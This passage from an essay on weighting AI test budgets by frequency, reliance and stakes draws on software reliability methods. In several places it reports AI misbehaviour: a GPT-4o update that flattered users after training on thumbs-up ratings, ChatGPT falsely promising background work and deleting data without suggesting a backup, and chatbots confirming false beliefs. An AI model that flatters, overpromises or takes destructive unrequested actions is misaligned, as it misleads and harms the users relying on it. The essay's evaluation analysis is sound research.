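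*DelusionEval* (2026) argues on similar grounds for testing chatbots on long, realistic conversations with vulnerable people, because general collections of chats don't cover them. This seems right for WildChat, where most conversations are short. In Sharma and colleagues' severe cases, users often built up a story of persecution over 30 to 50 exchanges or more. A test made of short conversations can't reproduce that, even if it accurately matches the topics people ask about. Recent private traffic contains long conversations, but a uniform sample would include few like these severe cases.

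### Less checking or better-aimed checking

Coding agents show more directly how people's habits change with experience. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can turn on full auto-approval. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions did this about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. The data cover only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published the results five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions was averaging about five a day.

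Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions, which makes growing complacency a less likely explanation for that pattern. Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, from inspecting every step before it happens to letting the agent run and stepping in when something goes wrong.

Anthropic's other Claude Code study gives this interpretation some support. It covered about 400,000 sessions, in which an AI classifier rated each user's expertise at the task. An expert's prompt set off about twelve actions, compared with about five for a novice's, so the experts delegated more. They also got better results. Novices' sessions ended in success with firm evidence, such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up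 without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5–7% for everyone else.

If people who delegate more also recover better from errors, more delegation does not necessarily mean a higher r. But expertise at a task is different from long use of the product, and a veteran Claude Code user can be a novice at tax law. The classifier also judged expertise partly by what users asked Claude to verify and whether they corrected it. It could therefore have labeled some users experts because they checked carefully, which makes it less surprising that experts handle errors well.

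The interruption figures have similar limits. In about 32% of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in another 17% they interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users had all the help they needed or wanted to take the next step themselves. So an interruption often doesn't mean the user caught an error. Beginners can also stop a bad action by refusing to approve it, which doesn't count as an interruption.

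The work may also have become harder. Suppose beginners' tasks contain a serious error in 10% of turns and veterans' more ambitious tasks contain one in 30%. Even if every interruption caught a serious error, in 100 turns beginners would catch 5 of 10 errors and veterans 9 of 30. The interruption rate would have risen while the share of errors caught fell. Anthropic mentions harder tasks as a possible explanation for the higher interruption rate, along with the default settings, which push new users towards approving each step.

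Some of the change may also come from which users stay. People who find that Claude Code does good work on their projects are more likely to reach 750 sessions, and they have better reasons to trust it. Comparing the same users' early and late sessions on similar tasks would help separate this effect from a change in habits, but the researchers would still need to know which actions were wrong to estimate r.

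Software is also easier to check than most work, since a programmer can run the code and its tests. In law, medicine or finance, checking an answer may take as much expertise as producing it. A heavy user in one of those fields could become just as relaxed about approving actions without getting better at noticing mistakes.

### Where risk and autonomy meet

Less supervision matters more when the agent is doing something dangerous. Anthropic looked at both factors together in a sample of 998,481 tool calls made through its API. Claude scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, and Anthropic then averaged the scores for groups of similar actions. Some examples:

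| Group of actions | Risk | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Installing disguised code that steals access keys | 6.0 | 8.0 |

Few groups scored high on both. Anthropic believes many of the most alarming ones, such as the stolen access keys, were security tests. A human appeared to be involved in 73% of calls, and only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. This is mostly reassuring, since it suggests people haven't yet handed over much dangerous work without supervision.

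Group averages can still hide individual dangerous actions. Cryptocurrency trading gets a risk score of only 2.2, but one large trade could ruin someone. Claude also tended to overestimate human involvement, so the 73% figure is probably too high. Humans had some involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on complex ones. Part of that gap is probably unavoidable, since approving every step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds.

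These scores describe actions, not people. Anthropic couldn't link API requests into sessions or tell how experienced the users were, so it can't say whether the users who auto-approve most also give agents the riskiest work, the combination that would raise expected harm most.

### Why ratings and complaints miss trusting users

User complaints can miss the same failures that a company's tests miss, because people only report mistakes they notice. Suppose a sceptical group and a trusting group each receive 100 wrong answers. The sceptics catch 60 and the trusting users catch 20, and both groups report one in ten of the errors they catch. The company then receives six complaints from the sceptics and two from the trusting users, even though the trusting users acted on 80 errors and the sceptics on 40. A team that set priorities by complaints would favour the sceptics, who needed less help.

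Ratings can miss failures and can even make them look like successes. Sharma and colleagues examined conversations that Claude users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion got a larger share of thumbs up than average. The share fell below average when there were signs that users had acted against their own values or adopted moral judgments that weren't their own, but it stayed above average when users appeared to have adopted false beliefs.

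People choose which conversations to rate, so the results may not hold for everyone. A user may also have good reasons to like a conversation with potential for distortion. Someone who asks for a direct answer at a stressful moment might be grateful to get one, and the rating doesn't show whether the advice was good. Still, high ratings are not good evidence that these conversations are harmless.

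OpenAI provided a public example of this on April 25, 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main ChatGPT model, that made it markedly more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI later said it had added a training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened other signals that had kept sycophancy in check. The update had done well on standard tests, and users in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test specifically for sycophancy and went ahead.

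The episode shows that average scores and user approval can both miss a serious fault, but not that the fault was concentrated among heavy or trusting users. The update changed the model for everyone, and many users noticed within days and complained loudly, which is partly why the problem became public quickly. It is unknown how many others believed the flattery. A sycophancy test on ordinary prompts might well have caught the fault without any special weighting.

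OpenAI has since tried using people's reactions less literally. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, had AI judges look for ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood got worse, even if the user didn't complain, and then work out whether the model had done something wrong. Such conversations were about twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave.

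In one case, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete data without specifying whether it should clear cells or remove whole rows. ChatGPT assumed whole rows and didn't suggest a backup, and the user lost everything. In another, ChatGPT promised to work in the background, which it couldn't do, and kept the user waiting for hours. Someone who read only the macro might have seen nothing wrong with it, so the user's reaction provided evidence that was missing from the reply.

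The judges also found problems that users seemed not to have noticed, which makes the method better than counting complaints. But the search still starts from a change in mood. It turned up one possible romance scam only because the user, who was asking someone else for money, sounded distressed. Sheahan calls that a fortunate catch. The search might have missed a cheerful scammer, or a user delighted to have a false belief confirmed, like those in Sharma and colleagues' data who gave high ratings after adopting false beliefs.

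Searching where violations are more likely helps find them but doesn't give a good estimate of how common they are. Suppose users' moods worsen in 10% of conversations, and violations occur in 2% of those and 1% of the rest. Out of 10,000 conversations, 20 violations would be in the group with worsening moods and 90 would be elsewhere. A search of that group would find violations in 2% of conversations, compared with 1.1% for a random search, but it would miss more than four fifths of all violations. A developer could use the targeted search to discover new kinds of failure and then count them in a random sample.

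### How to test the premise directly

The studies so far support some parts of the premise better than others. Emotional use is highly concentrated among a small minority of heavy users, and signs of distorted judgment are more common in conversations where the user is dependent or deferential. In one experiment, people with higher general trust acted on more wrong answers. It remains a conjecture that heavy users have a higher r or get wrong answers more often per request, and the coding data give some reason to doubt it for people who can test the results.

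A direct test would sample users instead of messages. Researchers would sort them by how much they use the system and, separately, by how much they say they trust it. With the users' consent, they would then collect some of each person's requests, have experts mark the wrong answers, and find out which of those the person acted on. This would give separate values of e and r for heavy trusting users, heavy sceptical users, and light users of both kinds.

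Most of the work would be finding enough wrong answers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between an r of 0.5 and an r of 0.6, the researchers would need about 385 wrong answers in each group, each from a different person. Taking several from each person is easier but less informative, because somebody who overlooks one mistake is more likely to overlook the next. If each user supplied 20 wrong answers with a correlation of 0.2 between them, the number needed would grow by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8, to about 1,850 per group. That is still only 93 people per group, which a large developer could manage.

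Evaluators could use the result to decide what to change. If heavy users get more wrong answers per request, a random sample of turns already includes those errors, and the developer only has to report heavy users separately. If heavy or trusting users act on a larger share of the wrong answers they get, counting errors will not reveal it, however large the sample, and the developer will have to measure r for each group.

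## Dividing a test budget by use, reliance and stakes

An evaluator who has rough values for f, r and s still has to decide how to allocate a limited number of test questions. This decision is separate from the choice of score, though people debating evaluation often merge the two. For example, an evaluator can estimate the frequency-weighted error rate without drawing questions by frequency.

Suppose a tester gives model A from the earlier example 400 writing questions, 100 code questions and 500 dose questions. At error rates of 4%, 6% and 10%, it should get about 72 of the 1,000 wrong, or 7.2%. That figure describes only the tester's odd mix. But the tester can also weight the error rate for each use by its real frequency:

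0.90 × 4% + 0.09 × 6% + 0.01 × 10% = 4.24%

The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it would be right on average over many repetitions of the test, as would an estimate from a sample drawn by frequency. A test full of dangerous questions can therefore still show how often the model fails in ordinary use, and people who disagree about the right score can work from the same results.

### Testing software the way people use it

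Software engineers faced both choices long before chatbots. John Musa, a software manager at Bell Labs in the 1970s, helped found software reliability engineering, which introduced the operational profile. Musa explains in *The Operational Profile* (1996) that the original aim was to make testing as realistic as possible, so that reliability measurements would be realistic too.

His main example in StickyMinds' *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper* is Fone Follower, a lightly disguised AT&T service that forwards a subscriber's calls and faxes to the number the subscriber has chosen for that time. Its operational profile includes tasks such as entering a phone number or processing a fax call. The team gave 17% of its 500 test cases, or 85, to processing fax calls, in line with that task's share of the profile. Within each task, the testers chose with equal probability among groups of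 inputs that the software handles differently, such as faxes forwarded to a local number.

The profile also determines how often testers run each case, but Musa adjusts these frequencies for critical operations and for operations carried over from earlier releases. So even the best-known version of testing by use makes some allowance for stakes.

The adjustment is harmless as long as testers undo it when they calculate the failure rate. If a critical operation makes up 1% of use but 10% of test runs, and fails in a fifth of those runs, it adds 2 percentage points to the raw failure rate but would add only 0.2 points in real use.

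### Hunting for bugs instead

Many testers choose test cases they expect to expose failures. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, call this debug testing and compare it with operational testing, in which test cases follow the operational profile. Earlier studies had mostly compared methods by how likely they were to find a failure, but Frankl and colleagues compared them by how reliable the software was after programmers had fixed everything the tests found.

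In their model, a program has several failure regions, each a set of inputs that a single fix would repair. Let q be the chance that an input in real use falls in a given region, and d the chance that a debug test does. A region survives only if every test misses it, so after T tests the expected failure rate in use is

testing by use: Σ q(1 − q)ᵀ

hunting for bugs: Σ q(1 − d)ᵀ

If there is only one region and both kinds of test cost the same, hunting is better whenever d is greater than q. If hunting tests cost more, hunting can be worse even when d is greater, because the comparison is then roughly between d and q, each multiplied by the number of tests of that kind the team can afford.

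When software has several bugs, testers need to find the ones that users run into. Frankl and colleagues describe a "debugger's nightmare", in which testers keep finding and fixing bugs that hardly anyone would have encountered, without making the software more reliable.

One of their examples has 20 failure regions. A large one causes a failure in 1 of every 1,000 uses, and 19 small ones each cause a failure in 1 of every 10,000. The hunters divide their tests equally among 20 parts of the program, each containing one region. They are good at finding the large region, since 5% of the tests in its part hit it, but they almost never hit the small ones.

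| Tests run | Failure rate left by testing by use | Failure rate left by hunting for bugs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00290 | 0.00290 |
| 400 | 0.00250 | 0.00226 |
| 1,318 | 0.00193 | 0.00193 |
| 10,000 | 0.00070 | 0.00190 |

Hunting for bugs does better at first because it soon removes the large region. It then stalls, while testing by use keeps removing small ones. Frankl and colleagues admit that the case looks contrived, but it seems right in general that the better method depends on how many tests a team can run and which bugs remain.

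Good instincts about where bugs are may not help much either. In another example, one large region fails in 1% of uses and five small ones fail in 0.1% each. Two teams run six tests each, one hunting for bugs and the other testing by use. The hunters have a 50% chance of finding each small region, but only one of their tests could find the large one, and it has a 1% chance of doing so. They are more likely to find at least one bug (97%, compared with 9% for the other team) but less likely to get the failure rate down to 1% or less (4.1%, compared with 5.8%), because all six of the other team's tests could find the large region.

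Pizza and Strigini (1998), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Testing Methods in Improving Programs*, extended the model to cover testers who don't know which of many possible faults their program contains. They also looked at how much the results vary between programs, since a method with a good average can still leave a few programs in a very bad state. They found stronger arguments for testing by use than earlier studies had.

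Testing by use, however, will almost never find a failure when failures are extremely rare. Hunting for failures is then the only hope of improving the software, but a hunt that finds nothing can't demonstrate that the software is safe.

These models assume that programmers repair each region perfectly and break nothing else, which is a poor fit for AI. In *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2019) point out that a single wrong output hardly helps debug a neural network, since there is no faulty line of code to correct. Retraining a chatbot on one missed dose question might fix a hundred others or none. The lessons about measuring failure rates apply to AI more easily. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) use operational profiles to estimate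 how often an image classifier or an underwater robot's software will fail in use.

Frankl and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis also leaves out the consequences of failure. It counts a bug as important only if users often run into it. Once consequences count, testing by use can find mostly errors that matter little. With model A, most of the errors it found would be in everyday writing, which causes little of the harm.

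### Adding the cost of each failure

Gutjahr (1995), in *Optimal test distributions for software failure cost estimation*, generalized existing measures of software reliability, including one by Stewart Weiss and Elaine Weyuker, into the expected cost of failure in real use. Gutjahr's main result is the test distribution that gives an unbiased estimate of this cost with the least possible variance. Weyuker also brought failure costs into the automatic generation of load tests, which check how software performs under heavy demand.

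The best distribution takes only a few steps to derive. Let p(x) be how often input x occurs in use, c(x) the cost if the software fails on it, and θ(x) the probability that it fails. (For a chatbot, θ is often somewhere between 0 and 1, because the same question can get a right answer one day and a wrong one the next.) The quantity to estimate is

C = Σ p·c·θ

1. Draw test inputs from any distribution q(x), which need not match use. When a test fails, record the cost c multiplied by p/q. When it passes, record zero. The factor p/q undoes the oversampling, so an input that the tester draws ten times as often as it occurs in use counts a tenth as much.
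2. The average record is Σ q·θ·c·(p/q), which equals Σ p·c·θ, or C. The estimate is therefore unbiased for any q, provided q is above zero wherever a costly failure is possible.
3. The variance of one record is the average of its square minus C². This comes to Σ (p·c·√θ)²/q − C². Only the first part depends on q.
4. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, Σ a²/q is never less than (Σ a)² when the values of q add up to 1, and the two are equal when q is proportional to a. Here a is p·c·√θ.

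The best distribution is therefore

q(x) ∝ p(x)·c(x)·√θ(x)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". An input that is twice as common, or whose failure costs twice as much, deserves twice as many tests. One that fails four times as often also deserves only twice as many, because the variability of a pass-or-fail result grows more slowly than the failure rate.

Reliance is already part of c, the average harm from a wrong output, if that average includes the cases in which the user catches the error and nothing happens. Then c = r·s, and the best share of the test budget for each kind of request is proportional to f·r·s·√e.

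### A thousand questions for model A

A tester can improve on this slightly by fixing the number of questions for each use in advance instead of leaving it to chance. Each use is then a stratum, and the best way to divide the questions among the strata is Neyman allocation. In the usual version, which *TS-Neyman* (2026) sets out, each stratum gets questions in proportion to its size multiplied by its standard deviation, a measure of how much results vary within it.

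For expected harm, f·r·s takes the place of size. The standard deviation of a right-or-wrong result is √(e(1 − e)), which is close to √e when errors are uncommon. For model A and 1,000 questions, the steps are:

| Use | f·r·s | √(e(1 − e)) | Product | Share of total | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday writing | 0.18 | 0.196 | 0.035 | 7.0% | 70 |
| Code | 0.45 | 0.237 | 0.107 | 21.3% | 213 |
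| Medication doses | 1.20 | 0.300 | 0.360 | 71.7% | 717 |
| Total | | | 0.502 | 100% | 1,000 |

The standard error measures how far the estimate is likely to be from the truth because of luck in the draw. With n questions for each use, it is

√( Σ (f·r·s)²·e(1 − e)/n )

Drawing by frequency gives 900 writing questions, 90 code questions and 10 dose questions. The three terms inside the root are about 0.000001 for writing, 0.000127 for code and 0.012960 for doses. They add up to 0.0131, so the standard error is 0.114. Model A's expected harm is only 0.154 per query, so this test would give a very imprecise estimate of it. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from having only ten dose questions.

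With 70, 213 and 717 questions, the terms are about 0.000018, 0.000054 and 0.000181. They add up to 0.00025, which gives a standard error of 0.016. A tester who drew questions by frequency would need about 52,000 to get the same standard error.

The choice of test plan could affect which model is released. Model B's expected harm is 0.070 lower than model A's. If each model answers its own set of 1,000 questions drawn by frequency, the standard error of that difference is about 0.137, so the test could easily favour the wrong model. With the second plan, the standard error is about 0.020, and a gap of 0.070 would be unlikely to arise by chance.

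The price is a less precise frequency-weighted error rate. It is still unbiased, but now 90% of its weight depends on 70 writing questions. A compromise can do well on both measures:

| Plan | Writing | Code | Doses | Standard error, expected harm | Standard error, frequency-weighted error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By frequency | 900 | 90 | 10 | 0.114 | 0.6 points |
| Best for expected harm | 70 | 213 | 717 | 0.016 | 2.1 points |
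| Compromise | 500 | 150 | 350 | 0.021 | 0.8 points |

A developer could use the compromise to publish both scores from one test. Each score would be a little less precise, but neither side would have to accept the other's weights. This seems a better use of 1,000 questions than either pure plan, unless the developer is certain that only one score matters.

The best way to divide a test budget also depends on how the decision is made. Neyman allocation minimises the error of a final estimate, but a company might instead check results as they come in and decide whether to ship an update once the evidence is strong enough. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) shows that Neyman allocation can then select too few of the prompts that matter most to the decision.

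### How much this saves on real models

The 52-fold saving in the example is unusually large because r × s varies so much between writing and doses. Most published tests on real models estimate ordinary error rates, which count a wrong dose the same as a wrong date, and their savings are usually much smaller.

In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to reduce the number of answers experts have to grade. They first have a smaller, cheaper model answer every question ten times. They sort the questions into five strata by how much its answers vary, since questions it answers inconsistently are probably hard for the larger model too. They then use the small model's consistency to guess the standard deviation in each stratum.

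On four benchmarks, this method needed 15% to 28% fewer graded answers than random sampling to reach the same precision, averaging 22.9% fewer. For GPT-5.4 on a set of graduate-level science questions, 22 graded answers gave the same precision as 30 chosen at random.

Better guesses of the standard deviations wouldn't have helped much. In a comparison on one benchmark, the method's average squared error was 83.7% of that of random sampling. With the true standard deviations, which nobody has in practice, it would have been 82.8%. Using the same strata but sampling each in proportion to its size gave 91.4%, so about half the benefit came from the strata and half from how the method allocated questions among them.

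Other gains range from tiny to considerable. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) used an AI judge's scores to decide which answers people should rate. On one set of preference data, this reduced the squared error of the estimate by 3% with one judge and 7% with another, but the same rule can make the estimate worse with a different judge or pool of questions. In Li and colleagues' work on image classifiers, their method needed about half as many labelled examples as random sampling. Savings like that matter when a label is expensive, as in their example of a scan that a hospital can classify for certain only by biopsy.

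The largest savings come when rare failures follow a pattern. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) made roughly 100,000 versions of each of a set of school maths problems by changing the names and numbers. "Five nines" means 99.999% accuracy, and checking that with random questions takes about 10 million questions for a standard error of a tenth of the failure rate.

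Kim and colleagues found that a few values caused most of the failures. In a problem about a juggler's blue golf balls, about 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, came when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. In one case the model calculated two sevenths of 84 as 12 instead of 24. Their method starts with random versions of a problem, notes which values appear in the failures, draws those values more often in the next round, and repeats this ten times. It then corrects for the oversampling, as in the derivation above.

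In the best case, on one problem with one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the method needed 156 times fewer test runs than random sampling. A failure in that case meant that a majority vote among 16 of the model's answers was wrong. With four answers per vote, the saving on the same problem was only 1.06 times. The saving was less than fivefold in about three quarters of the comparisons with the same settings.

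Voting favours the method because it removes one-off slips and leaves the inputs that the model gets wrong consistently. Chatbot users normally see a single answer, so the biggest savings apply to a kind of failure that they don't experience directly. (Voting also explains a small difference in the mathematics. Kim and colleagues give the best distribution as proportional to p·θ, without the square root. That is the same as p·√θ only if every input either always fails or never does, and voting pushes inputs towards those extremes.)

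The method revealed differences that an ordinary benchmark would miss. On one problem, gpt-oss-20b failed on 0.025% of versions and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 0.061%, although both would score above 99.9%.

### What the tester has to know first

The formula for the best plan includes the error rates, which the test is meant to measure. *Position* (2025) proposes the usual solution, which is to ask a few questions of every kind first, estimate the standard deviations from the results, and use those estimates to divide the rest of the budget. *TS-Neyman* instead updates its estimates throughout the test.

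In the example, a tester could skip this step. Dividing the questions by f·r·s alone gives 98, 246 and 656, and the standard error is still 0.016 to three decimal places. Even a tester who believed that the dose error rate was 1% instead of 10% would get a standard error of only 0.018. The guesses matter little here because error rates between 4% and 10% correspond to standard deviations between 0.20 and 0.30. They would matter far more if one kind of request failed once in ten tries and another once in 100,000.

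A small pilot can distort the division of a test budget more than a bad guess would. Model A gets a tenth of dose questions wrong, but a pilot of ten would reveal no errors about 35% of the time. A tester who took that result literally would estimate a standard deviation of zero and ask no more dose questions. Liu and colleagues avoid this by adding a constant to every estimated standard deviation, so that a stratum with no observed errors still gets a share of the tests.

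Large correction weights can also make an estimate unreliable. Suppose a kind of request makes up 1% of use, but a badly designed plan draws it only once in 100,000 questions. Each such question then has to count 1,000 times. In a test of 1,000 questions, there is about a 99% chance that none will appear, so the estimate will leave out any errors on that kind of request. If one does appear and the model gets it wrong, that one answer raises the estimated error rate to at least 100%. The estimate is still unbiased, but that guarantees little about the result of any one test.

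*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that gaps of this kind can make an estimate collapse, even when the new sampling plan finds more failures than random sampling would. Liu and colleagues had a similar problem. Before settling on strata, they gave each question its own correction weight, which did no better than random sampling. The small model was sometimes confident about questions that were hard for the larger one, and the few of those that were sampled had very large weights. Within a stratum, all questions have the same weight, so one bad guess by the small model distorts the estimate less.

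Kim and colleagues limit the weights by drawing some questions from the original distribution. If at least a tenth are drawn this way, no answer can have a weight above ten. This makes the estimate slightly less efficient when the sampling plan is good, but it prevents the very large errors that a poor plan can cause.

Rare failures are the hardest for these methods to estimate. According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), importance sampling over inputs often finds none that trigger the rarest behaviours, so it estimates their probability as zero. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample replies instead of inputs. Their method looks for partly finished replies that seem to be heading towards a failure and uses more of the test budget to continue those. This can show how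 likely a given prompt is to lead to a failure, but someone still has to choose the prompts.

No correction can account for a kind of request that nobody thought to include. If the tester's list covers only writing, code and doses, questions about which cleaning products are safe to mix go untested. The estimate then leaves out errors on those questions, and the standard error does not reflect the omission.

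The best protection against overlooking a use is probably to draw part of the test at random from real traffic. In the example, a tester could draw 200 questions this way and divide the other 800 by the harm formula, which would raise the standard error only from 0.016 to 0.017. A forgotten use that made up 1% of traffic would have about an 87% chance of appearing among the 200. One that made up 0.01% would probably not appear, so testers would still have to think of rare and dangerous uses themselves.

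### Where reliance comes in

None of the studies named in this section chooses its test cases by measured reliance. The closest is probably *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (Haensel, Adriano and colleagues, 2020), which divides tests of self-driving cars according to how often cars meet each driving situation, how likely a hazard such as a burst tyre is, and how severe the resulting accident would be. It has no separate factor for whether a driver takes over in time, which would be the nearest equivalent of a user catching a chatbot's mistake.

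Their scheme also has a different aim, which is to make the total risk as low as possible. It assumes that the software has passed every test so far, and puts the chance of failure after t passed tests at 1/(2 + t). An untested situation therefore counts as failing half the time, which gives testers a strong reason to try it. Total risk is lowest when 2 + t is proportional to the square root of each situation's weight. With f·r·s as the weights, 1,000 tests of model A's three uses would split into about 193, 306 and 501. This split is more even than under Neyman allocation because the first few tests of any use reduce its assumed risk the most.

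Leaving reliance out of the sampling may not matter much, as long as it stays in the score. If the tester in the example sets r to 1 for every use when dividing the questions, the split becomes 178, 216 and 606. The standard error of the expected harm rises only from 0.016 to 0.017, because stakes vary far more than reliance does. Leaving r out of the score is much worse, because it would raise model A's estimated harm from 0.154 to 0.29 per query, as if users acted on every error.

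So reliance data are more useful for interpreting a test than for choosing its questions. Collecting them also uses part of the budget. The standard errors above treat r as known exactly, but an r of 0.6 for doses, measured from 92 wrong answers, has a standard error of about 0.05. This adds an uncertainty of about 0.010 to the estimate of expected harm. Quadrupling the test to 4,000 questions would cut the sampling error from 0.016 to 0.008 but would not reduce the 0.010 that comes from r. By then, the evaluator would do better to show more people wrong answers about doses than to ask the model more questions.

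## When the weights are wrong, and who should set them

Nobody measured the figure of 200 for a wrong medication dose in the three-use example. It could be badly wrong, and so could the frequencies and reliance rates. These errors matter only if they are large enough to change a decision.

### How far off the weights can be

When only the stakes are wrong, model B stays ahead as long as a dose error is more than 5 times as harmful as a writing error, so the assumed ratio of 200 could be almost 40 times too high without changing the choice. A rough guess about stakes can therefore be good enough for choosing a model but useless for predicting how much harm it will do. If the true ratio were 20, model A's expected harm would be 0.046 per query instead of 0.154.

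Errors in several weights also multiply. If the frequency, reliance rate and stakes for doses were each 3.5 times too high, their product would be about 43 times too high, and model A would be the better choice after all.

An evaluator who can't estimate the stakes precisely can still compare how much harm each wrong choice would cause. Suppose a wrong dose might be anywhere from 1 to 200 times as bad as a clumsy email. If the true figure is 1, choosing B causes about 14 extra units of harm per 10,000 requests (362 rather than 348). If it is 200, choosing A causes 702 extra units. B is the safer choice unless the low figure is far more likely.

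If evaluators publish the break-even point, readers who know roughly how serious errors are in their own work don't need an official weight. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) suggests this for claims about the time that AI saves. In one example, a tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks. It is worth using if an error takes less than 18 ÷ 0.03 = 600 minutes to deal with later.

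### Reporting results over a range of weights

A break-even point works when one weight is in doubt, but when several are, an evaluator can recalculate the scores under different sets of weights and report which model wins under each. Manik and Wang (2026) did this for seven models on four tests in *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models*. The two leading setups were Google's Gemma-4-26B-A4B without worked examples in its prompt and the smaller Gemma-4-E4B with them.

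| Test | Stated weight | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 40% | 79.4% | 75.2% |
| Harder maths (MATH, levels 1–3) | 30% | 69.3% | 69.3% |
| Science (ARC-Challenge) | 20% | 94.5% | 89.1% |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 10% | 61.8% | 71.4% |
| Score with the stated weights | | 77.6% | 75.8% |
| Score with equal weights | | 76.3% | 76.3% |

The larger model won under the stated weights and under three other sets that emphasised science or one of the maths tests. Manik and Wang list the smaller model as the winner under equal weights and under weights that emphasised TruthfulQA. But the equal-weights result is a tie, since each model's accuracy works out to 726 right answers out of 952. With more questions, the smaller model led by only 0.2 percentage points.

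The table also shows that the smaller model takes the lead once TruthfulQA counts for more than about 24% of the score, if the other three tests keep their relative weights. This threshold is more useful than a list of winners because a reader can judge whether misconceptions deserve a quarter of the total. The choice of model may not depend on the weights, though. The larger model's lead of 1.8 points under the stated weights could easily be due to chance, and the larger model needs 48 gigabytes of graphics memory, compared with 15 for the smaller one.

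Rankings stay stable in most checks of this kind, as they did in the medical and banking tests. *DSAEval* (2026), which tests AI agents on data science, tried 66 combinations of weights for reasoning, code and final results. One model came first in 60 of them, and another came first in the six that put the most weight on code. In *StoreBench* (2026), where agents run an online shop, the top four stayed in the same order under three weightings. The rankings are probably stable because the same models do well at most of the things measured, which isn't true of models A and B.

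A high overall correlation can also hide changes in order among entries with similar scores. *ABAQUS* (2026) scores languages by the resources available for language technology. When it multiplied each weight by a random factor between 0.5 and 1.5, the new rankings had an average correlation of 0.989 with the original. But with equal weights, the original order within one band of similar scores mostly disappeared (correlation 0.220).

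Reweighting can neither reveal nor repair a faulty test. Manik and Wang found that option A was the correct answer to all 500 of their TruthfulQA questions. Phi-4-Reasoning, a Microsoft model, had scored 100% with worked examples. After they shuffled the options and revised the procedure, it scored under 1%, mostly because the grader could no longer find an answer in its output.

### When people start using the system differently

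Even accurate frequencies go out of date. Software testers face this problem before every release, because they have to guess how customers will use a product. In *Robust Dynamic Selection of Tested Modules in Software Testing Process*, Cao, Dong and colleagues (2013) looked for the test plan that performs best under the worst pattern of use the tester considers plausible.

In their example, a program has two parts and the tester can run 40 tests. Users will spend half their time on each part, but the tester knows only that the first part's share is between 48% and 62%. The cautious plan gives up 0.8% of the reliability that a fully informed tester would achieve. A tester who wrongly plans for 62% gives up 3.4%.

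A guess can sometimes do better than the cautious plan. A tester who planned for 56% would lose only 0.7%, slightly less than with the cautious plan. The cautious plan protects against a bad guess, but for a range this narrow it may not be worth the trouble.

Bishop, in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, asks what happens to a reliability guarantee when use changes. Suppose programmers fix every fault that testing reveals, and one fault causes a failure with probability λ per run. The chance that it survives T tests and then causes a failure on the next run is λ(1 − λ)ᵀ. This chance never exceeds 1/(2.718 × T), because testing has probably removed the fault if λ is high, and the fault seldom causes a failure if λ is low. With N faults, the failure rate is at most N/(2.718 × T).

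The guarantee holds only if people use the program as the testers did. For a new pattern of use, Bishop multiplies it by

S = Σ (share of the code) × (new rate of use ÷ rate of use in testing)

with the sum running over the parts of the program. Take a program with three parts of equal length, a common part that always runs and two branches. If the tests split evenly between the branches and users later choose one of them 99% of the time, S = (1 + 1.98 + 0.02)/3 = 1, so the guarantee doesn't change. If the tests followed a 99-to-1 split and users later divide evenly, S = (1 + 0.505 + 50)/3, or about 17.

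The effect was larger in a program that decides when to shut down a nuclear reactor. When Bishop tested it mostly with mid-range inputs but assumed that inputs in use would be mostly extreme, S was about 346. When the tests covered the range evenly, S was at most 1.21 for the patterns he tried. A test that closely matches current use can therefore be the most fragile when use changes. Bishop would still keep realistic tests, but he recommends adding tests of rarely used parts and monitoring how people use the program after release.

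Covering rare uses is also an advantage when testing a language model, although the formula doesn't transfer directly because it assumes that faults sit in particular stretches of code. Suppose dose questions rise from 1% to 10% of requests and writing falls to 81%. An evaluator can reweight the old results by the new frequencies and estimate model A's error rate at 4.78%, without asking any new questions. If the test had only ten dose questions, the standard error rises from 0.6 to 1.1 percentage points. With the earlier compromise plan, which had 350 dose questions, it stays below 0.8 points.

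This works only if the questions within each kind stay about as difficult as before. If people who used to ask about paracetamol start asking about chemotherapy, the evaluator needs new questions.

### Better systems and less checking

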